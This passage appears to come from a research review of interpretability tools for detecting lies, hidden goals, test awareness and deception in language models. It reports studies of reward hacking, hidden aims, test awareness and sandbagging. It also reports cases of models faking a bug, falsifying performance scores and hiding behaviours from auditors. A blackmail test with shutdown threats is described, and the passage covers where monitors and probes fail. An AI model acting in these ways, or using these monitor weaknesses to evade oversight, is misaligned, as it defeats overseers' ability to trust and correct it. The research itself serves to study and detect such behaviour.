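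A different mechanism appeared when the model had already answered correctly and the user only asked, "Are you sure?" Only four of the ten most influential heads were the same. Probes could decode the original correct answer from several of the new heads, and copying in those heads' earlier outputs helped restore it. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress the correct answer. This is the best evidence for suppression of a true answer, but the answer was also written in the conversation, so the heads could read it from there.

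### A peak that may not be a reversal

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports a late reversal in two of three models. At each layer, Pandey used the logit lens to measure how far a model favoured disagreeing with a false claim, then compared the average for prompts where the model ended up disagreeing with the average for those where it ended up agreeing. In Gemma 2 2B, the difference between these averages peaked at layer 19 of 26, at more than twice its final value. In Mistral 7B, it peaked at layer 30 of 32, at 89% above its final value. In Llama 3.1 70B, it was largest at the last layer, with no earlier peak.

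The difference can peak even if the agreeing runs never favoured the truth. Suppose the disagreeing runs score 15 in the middle layers and 4 at the end, while the agreeing runs score −5 throughout. The difference then falls from 20 to 9, roughly as it does in Gemma, even though the agreeing runs always favoured the false claim. Plotting the two groups separately would show whether the agreeing runs ever favoured the truth.

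Pandey's stronger evidence concerns a feature rather than an answer. In all 12 models in the main comparison, mostly the same attention heads respond to false statements and to mistaken users. Silencing these heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, but barely changed its accuracy in judging isolated statements (69% to 70%), so the heads help that model resist mistaken users. They could signal to later layers that a claim is wrong even if the model never drafted "no" as an answer.

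A reversal could also take place over several tokens. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) examines whether a model's sycophantic answer is fixed at the start of its written reasoning or develops along the way. It reads each layer at successive points in the reasoning, using tuned lenses trained for Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2.

### Told to lie

Instructions to lie provide a clearer test, because the model has to avoid the truth, not just accept someone else's error. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, told Llama 3.1 8B to lie about the capital of Australia. Chat software inserts a few formatting tokens between the user's question and the model's reply. At these positions, the logit lens showed "Sydney" and "Melbourne" in the intermediate and later layers, and the next formatting token only at the end. The candidate lies were therefore present before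 the model began its reply.

Disabling feed-forward steps at the formatting tokens had the most effect in roughly the first 15 layers, and without those steps the model often answered truthfully. Information from "Australia" reached the formatting tokens at around layer 10, and information from the instruction to lie reached them at layers 11 and 12. The result reached the last position at around layer 13. Disabling 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads cut lying to about its usual error rate on such questions. Most of the processing that selects the lie thus seems to happen in the lower half of the model's 32 layers.

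In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) draw a different conclusion from the same model. They told the model to label statements as true or false, either honestly or dishonestly, and trained separate probes for each instruction to predict its output. The probes performed best around layer 14. The researchers suggest that the model still represents the facts at this depth and that later layers switch the answer.

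Long and colleagues' probes can't distinguish a true answer that is reversed later from a lie that is already in place. Llama 3.1 8B labeled 97% of simple statements correctly when told to be honest, but only 10% when told to be dishonest. If a model's answers are nearly always the opposite of the truth, a probe can predict them either by detecting the truth and reversing it or by detecting the lie. Training a probe on the honest runs and testing it on the dishonest ones, as Mallen and colleagues did with Alice and Bob, would show which it detects. Long and colleagues also found that the instruction to be dishonest changes the model's features most at around layers 10 to 15, which fits the early timing in the capital-of-Australia experiment.

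### Four explanations for an early correct answer

Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks the model to confirm it. The lens shows "No" in the middle layers, but the model answers "Yes". The model may have represented the correct answer and then suppressed it, but at least three other explanations fit the same readings.

| What the early "No" could be | Result that would support it |
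| --- | --- |
| Knowledge that later layers suppress | Later components detect the "No" and lower its score; disabling them brings it back |
| A common answer that happens to be right | The lens also shows "No" when the user correctly names Canberra |
| Imitation of the context | The reading changes when an earlier "No" in the conversation becomes "Yes" |
| An artefact of the lens | Another lens doesn't show "No", or removing its direction doesn't affect later layers |

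On a single prompt, a model's default answer can be mistaken for knowledge. If the early layers favour "positive" by default, as in Pythia-6.9B, every correctly labelled negative film review would look like a late correction, and every positive review that the model got wrong would look like suppressed knowledge. Halawi and colleagues guarded against this by comparing each label's probability with its own median across the dataset, and by using equal numbers of each label in the examples. A monitor watching one conversation can't make that comparison unless someone has measured the medians beforehand.

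To test whether the early answers came from imitation, Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", whose meaning a model can learn only from the examples. The early answers were then no better than guessing, so those in the original experiment must have relied on what the words ordinarily mean. Imitation is harder to rule out in the "Are you sure?" experiment, because the correct answer is already in the conversation.

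The tuned lens can produce an especially misleading artefact here. It is trained on ordinary text, where a vector that marks a claim as false usually leads to "No". If the prompt pushes the model toward "Yes", the lens may still decode that vector as "No", even though no layer represented "No" as the answer. The lens would then have detected the model's representation of the claim as false, not an answer that later layers replaced.

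Restoring the correct answer by disabling part of the model doesn't prove that the part was suppressing it. When Chen and colleagues removed the heads that carry the user's opinion, the correct answer returned, but the lens had found no correct answer for those heads to suppress. The model could retrieve the correct answer but had been steered toward a different one. To show suppression, researchers need evidence that the correct answer was already present and that later components acted against it.

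Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data, so the model couldn't have copied it. Methods based on the logit lens helped recover it. But the model only withholds the word rather than stating a false one, so it doesn't need to reverse an answer between layers.

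A model that settles on a lie early would show no late reversal. Its readings could rise as smoothly toward "Sydney" as an honest model's do toward "Canberra". Chen and colleagues could find the opinion's influence because they also ran the same question without the opinion. If a lie comes from training rather than the prompt, there may be no sentence to remove to get an honest run for comparison.

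## Reading unspoken intentions from the middle layers

Researchers can check a false answer against the true one, but they have no such reference for a goal. A goal here means anything inside a model that keeps steering its output toward some result, such as more people buying bottled water. Such a goal could take several forms, and a search that suits one form can miss another.

### Forms a goal could take

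If the hierarchical account holds, a goal of recommending bottled water could be one high-level feature, roughly "a chance to recommend bottled water". The model would build it at some layer from simpler features, such as "the user wants advice" and "this concerns drinks", and later layers would act on it. Earlier layers would contain only the simpler features. To find the high-level feature, researchers could train a probe at each layer to distinguish requests where the recommendation fits from those where it doesn't. They could also use a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels. They would then remove the candidate feature during a forward pass and check whether the recommendations stop.

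Under the refinement account, many layers could each push slightly in the same direction. Suppose each of 80 layers adds 0.05 to the score of "bottled". Softmax exponentiates the scores, so one layer multiplies the word's odds by e^0.05, or about 1.05, while all 80 together multiply them by e⁴, or about 55. Skipping one layer would still leave a factor of about 52, so researchers who tested the layers one at a time would see almost no effect. They would have to add up all the layers' contributions over many prompts, then compare the total with the same total for the model before the training that might have created the goal. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) makes a related comparison, using versions of the Jacobian lens to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

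A model might also hold a concept in its middle layers only while using it, as Sonnet 4.5 does with "spider" when it works out how many legs a spider has. If a model had a goal involving bottled water, its vectors might contain no sign of it while the model translated a legal contract. Finding such a goal requires reading the right tokens in a situation where the goal matters. The Jacobian lens suits this search because it needs only one matrix multiplication per layer and doesn't require anyone to name the concept in advance. These readings matter more now because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as AISI reported in December 2026. Models can also leave specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, as 凤凰网科技 noted.

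### A blackmail test

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a well-known test of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The table shows words that the lens ranked highly at several points before the model had written anything.

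| What the model has just read | Words on the lens |
| --- | --- |
| Emails about the affair | leverage, black(mail), compromise, scandal |
| The end of the incriminating email | evidence, confirmed, leaked |
| The shutdown announcement | threat, survival, shutdown, self, preservation |
| A timestamp showing that the shutdown is near | destruction, death, shutdown |
| The last token before its reply | leverage, threatening, assassination, murder, solution |

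The vectors at these positions depend only on the prompt, even though the sequence looks like a plan forming. The same readings therefore come before every reply the model might give, whether or not it contains a threat. Most people reading those emails would probably think of blackmail too. In 180 unaltered runs, 30 on each of six versions of the test, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail, so an auditor who took "leverage" for an intention would have raised a false alarm each time.

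The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggested that the model recognised the scene as staged. To test whether this recognition affected its behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 words and word pieces, such as "fictional", "simulation" and "mock", from the middle layers at every token. After the removal, the model stated that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

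If the runs are independent, a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. But removing 28 directions across most of the stack could also disturb the model in other ways. Removing the directions for 28 unrelated words would show how much of the effect comes from test awareness. A sparse autoencoder provides some separate support. One of its features responds to hoax papers, April Fools' articles and the blackmail prompt. With that feature suppressed, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28.

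In most of the altered runs the model still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour depended only partly on recognising the test. The experiment located that recognition but did not locate a goal. A similar test for intention would remove "leverage" and "threatening" from the runs that end in blackmail and check whether the model behaves differently.

Some readings from other audits correspond more closely to what the model then did. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software, so it inserted one and prepared to report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the verb "add", before any word about deception appeared in the model's text. In another, Opus 4.6 edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the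 false figures. Because "manipulation" describes what the model is doing at that point, an auditor has much less to infer than with "leverage".

### Two models with implanted aims

Nobody knows Sonnet 4.5's actual intentions in the blackmail test, so the test can't show whether the lens reads them correctly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also used model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw.

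MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about cheating at programming tasks, then rewarded it for its results on coding exercises. It learned to exploit flaws in the grading and began to misbehave in ways it hadn't been trained to. Safety training later made it behave well in chat, but not in longer coding work. Gurnee and colleagues compared four versions of the model: one trained on neither the documents nor the exercises, one trained only on the documents, one trained on both, and one that also received the safety training.

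They gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test that the code had to pass. They counted how often "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" or a variant reached the lens's top ten in the middle layers. They did this at the colon after "Assistant", at an "I" they had inserted as the first word of the reply, and over the first 20 tokens of a reply the model wrote itself.

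One request was for a function to check credit-card numbers. At the inserted "I", the clean version showed "code", "request" and "prompt", while the other three showed "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "deliberately". The same contrast held across the 40 requests. The deception words were most frequent at the "I" and less frequent in the replies the models wrote themselves. None of the versions showed them on requests unrelated to coding, which fits a flaw specific to coding.

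The version trained only on the documents complicates this result, because it already showed many of the deception words before the exercises in which the model learned to exploit the grading. The exercises strengthened the signal and the safety training weakened it, so the signal does follow the flaw to some extent. But the documents describe cheating on code, and may only have taught the model to associate coding requests with cheating. At that stage, the lens can't distinguish this association from a disposition to cheat.

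Marks and colleagues made the other model organism by using invented documents to teach a model that reward models, which score replies during training, have exploitable biases. These supposed biases include a preference for recipes that contain chocolate and for replies that recommend bottled water. The model learned to exploit them and to hide that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues recorded whether "reward" or "bias" was in the lens's top 25 at the start of the model's replies to three kinds of prompt.

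| Kind of prompt | Example | "Reward" or "bias" on the lens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | What is 17 times 23? | Often |
| Touches on one of the biases | Give me a recipe for banana bread | Most often |
| About the model itself | Tell me about yourself | Often |

In a comparison model without the implanted aim, neither word appeared on any prompt. The logit lens showed neither word in the flawed model.

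The multiplication question gives the model no opportunity to please a biased judge, yet the words still appear. This would be surprising if the model represented the concept only while using it. The words appear alongside "AI", "assistant" and "bot", so they may be part of a lasting representation of itself. If so, this kind of aim would be easier to find, since an auditor could use any prompt. But Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't would have to pick "reward" and "bias" out of a list made up mostly of ordinary words about chatbots.

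Neither experiment tested whether the words drive the flawed behaviour, for example by removing "reward" and "bias" and checking whether the banana bread still contains chocolate. Gurnee and colleagues did run a test like this on a disposition toward honesty. They cut off transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 at work partway through, added a question asking the model to reflect, and trained it to answer with reflections based on Anthropic's written principles. The later tests never asked it to reflect.

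In one test, Haiku had to summarise the progress of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had faked one. The summaries were scored from 0 for a full admission to 1 for presenting the fake as real, and the training lowered Haiku's average from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also became more prominent on the lens. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the untrained model's at 0.25. In a set of role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive users, the training lowered a similar score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the directions for 63 words raised the trained model's score to 0.23 and the untrained model's to 0.48.

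Training can therefore create a disposition that depends on concepts in the middle layers. But this training worked by changing how the model would respond if asked, and the Jacobian lens finds directions by their effect on a model's output. A disposition created by rewarding actions might be much harder to read with the lens.

### From words to a score

A few striking words on a transcript are hard to compare with a few on another, so Gurnee and colleagues also built a numerical score for test awareness. With p for the probability the Jacobian lens gives a word, the score is

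½ (log p(fictional) + log p(simulation)) − average log p of 100 unrelated words

averaged over the middle layers. The unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar", correct for shifts that affect all words equally.

They compared the lens score with a natural-language autoencoder, a pair of trained models in which one describes a vector in words and the other rebuilds the vector from the description. In audits of Opus 4.6, the autoencoder had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions for unspoken awareness of a test. The lens score separated these positions from a sample of the unflagged ones with an AUROC of 0.853.

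With only 198 flagged positions, an AUROC of 0.853 isn't good enough for an alarm. A threshold that caught all of them and wrongly flagged only 5% of the rest would still raise about 4,700 false alarms. The lens score can't do even that well, because such a threshold implies an AUROC of at least 0.95. Some of the apparent false alarms might be real awareness that the autoencoder missed.

The score is more useful for comparing groups of prompts. When Gurnee and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to resemble real use, the average score fell on all eleven, and the drop was clear on eight. Of 16 pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's models, 12 scored higher than real coding sessions. Ten scored higher than real chats, so by this measure the model represented the other six as no more artificial than an ordinary conversation.

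Gurnee and colleagues also gave lens readings to an automated auditor to help it judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented in six transcripts. The auditor could request the lens's top 25 words at any position, but only from one layer, 71% of the way up the stack. A second model scored the auditor's answers out of ten for correctness and evidence. On four of the six transcripts, the auditor with the lens did about as well as one with the natural-language autoencoder.

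In one of the other two, a user showed the model a rule that rewarded even numbers, then asked for a random odd number, and the model answered 42. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", and the auditor drew only weak conclusions from them. That auditor scored 4.5, while the auditor with the autoencoder scored 10. The comparison is biased towards the autoencoder, because human analysts had used it to establish which claims were true. Even so, an auditor given a list of separate words often has to guess how they fit together.

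### A probe trained to detect deception

Unlike the lens, a probe needs examples of deception, but it gives a single number that can serve as an alarm. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published such a probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced it on Llama 3.3 70B. The probe reads the residual stream after layer 22 of 80, at every token of a reply. On role-playing conversations, the reproduction reached an AUROC of 0.963, matching the original. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 86.7% of the deceptive replies.

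The probe's usefulness depends on how common deception is. If 100 of 100,000 replies were deceptive, the probe would catch about 87 of them and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one flag in 12 would be correct. Deception in role-play may also be easier to detect than other deception. A model playing a dishonest character could represent "I am playing a liar", and a probe that learned to detect this would miss a model that deceives without playing a character.

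Layer 22 is 28% of the way through Llama, a depth at which the Jacobian lens shows mostly noise in Sonnet 4.5. The two results come from different models, but they suggest that a trained probe can find information about deception at depths where a lens shows no relevant words. The probe may be detecting a feature of the situation that later layers use to produce the lie, so the results don't show that Llama decides to deceive at layer 22.

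Sparse autoencoders have given mixed results. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), they failed to detect deception in the test the study is named after. With 149 prompts about insider trading, some patterns in the features did separate a 70-billion-parameter Llama's replies into those that made the trade, those that found it but didn't make it, and refusals. These replies say openly different things, so they are easier to tell apart than a lie and a sincere statement with the same wording.

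Asking a model about its intentions also produces false alarms. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 questions about sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) to models that had not been trained to do it. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly answered yes to three of them, and Llama 3.1 8B to six. Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI made no such errors.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A comparison of tools is fairer if the auditor does not know what it is looking for. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, show in many replies. Others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

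The researchers implanted each behaviour with either 40,000 invented documents that describe it or 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with ordinary ones. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. In one, the models imitated replies with the confessions removed. The other, KTO, also penalised the original confessions.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the investigator. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

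With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It used another model to write many varied text openings, which the audited model then continued, often revealing what it had learned in training. The five tools that read or changed internal vectors helped less, and how much they helped depended on how the flaw got into the model.

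| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of the five internal tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Imitation | Up 6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Imitation | Up less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | Down 3.8 points |

The logit lens, applied at layer 50 of 80, helped little with any kind of model. Sparse autoencoders also added little on average but helped with one model, which opposed AI regulation. On that model, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 when it also had features about AI policy and criticism of government to follow up. Several other tools did better on the same model, succeeding in up to 15 of 16 runs.

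*AuditBench* appeared before the Jacobian lens, so it doesn't show how that lens would compare, but part of its result would probably apply to that lens too. Sheshadri and colleagues took their lens and autoencoder readings from 50 general prompts. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's own researchers, and none of the internal tools helped to find it. If the model represents this favouritism only when such a researcher is present, readings from general prompts won't contain it. Another tool made the audited model write users' messages. On the models trained by imitation not to confess, it revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic.

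Some tools also found the evidence without helping the investigator. For example, one model wrote programs that gave the expected answers to known tests instead of solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering models toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

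### Why a word on the lens is not an intention

A monitor that flagged every appearance of "blackmail" on the lens would react to instructions as well as plans. When Gurnee and colleagues merely mentioned a concept in a prompt, the concept reached the top of the lens output on most trials, even though the model was copying an unrelated sentence. This happened about as often when they told the model not to think about the concept. So a system prompt that forbids blackmail might well make "blackmail" appear on the lens.

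The context can also produce words that look incriminating. In one audit, Opus 4.6 received a wrong result from a calculator and replaced it with the right one without saying so. Just before the result arrived, the lens showed "hiding". Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which described calls to the tool as private. Someone who saw only the lens could easily read the word as a sign of a plan to deceive.

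Other words the lens shows are judgments about the user's situation. When a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" while Sonnet 4.5 was still processing the message. Some readings have no visible effect on what the model does. The researchers forced Sonnet 4.5 to begin a reply by choosing an option it had earlier rejected. The lens then showed "BUT", yet in 88% of cases the model still argued for that option.

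A list of words also leaves out the relations between them. "Executive", "blackmail" and "refuse" could describe a model that refuses to blackmail an executive, or one that plans blackmail if the executive refuses a demand. A similar ambiguity arose with the late reversals of correct answers, where an early "No" had several explanations and only interventions could distinguish them. Nanda expects many false positives and sees the lens mainly as a source of hypotheses, which auditors must test by other means.

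Auditors can also mislead themselves by choosing the words and layers that happen to fit. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) guards against part of this problem by taking its range of layers from Gurnee and colleagues' work instead of choosing the range that best separates its own examples. It also tests the readings at 11 points across the prompt, the reasoning and the reply.

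The opposite error, missing an intention that is there, is harder to measure. Sonnet 4.5 can keep track of line lengths without the lens showing any number, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour could become automatic in the same way if training reinforces it enough. They do not claim that every sophisticated plan must pass through the part of the vector that the lens reads. Nanda adds that if only one part of a model writes a concept and only one other part reads it, the two may use a direction of their own. The lens seems more likely to miss a narrow, well-practised habit, such as inserting a flaw into one kind of program, than a plan the model has to improvise.

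### Whether implanted flaws are a fair test

Almost all the evidence that these methods can find a hidden aim comes from flaws that researchers implanted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that they trained their models briefly and narrowly on one behaviour, and cite Minder and colleagues' finding that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's vectors. Flaws that develop gradually in ordinary training may be more diffuse. Models that learned a behaviour from documents are also easier to audit than models that learned it from conversations. The Jacobian lens succeeded on two models with implanted aims, and both had learned from invented documents.

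*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that the training method strongly affects how interpretable an implanted flaw is. In one test, the researchers average the difference between the flawed model's vectors and a reference model's, then add the result to the flawed model's vectors while it answers 20 prompts unrelated to the flaw. Another language model compares these replies with ordinary ones and guesses the flaw. The test can work only if the difference points consistently toward the flaw.

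Implanted flaws can be hard to find. On *AuditBench*'s hardest models, which learned from conversations and were trained with KTO not to confess, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A natural flaw could be even harder to find, because there may be no clean version of the model to compare it with. If the push toward bottled water had grown slightly in each layer throughout training, every saved version of the model might contain some of it.
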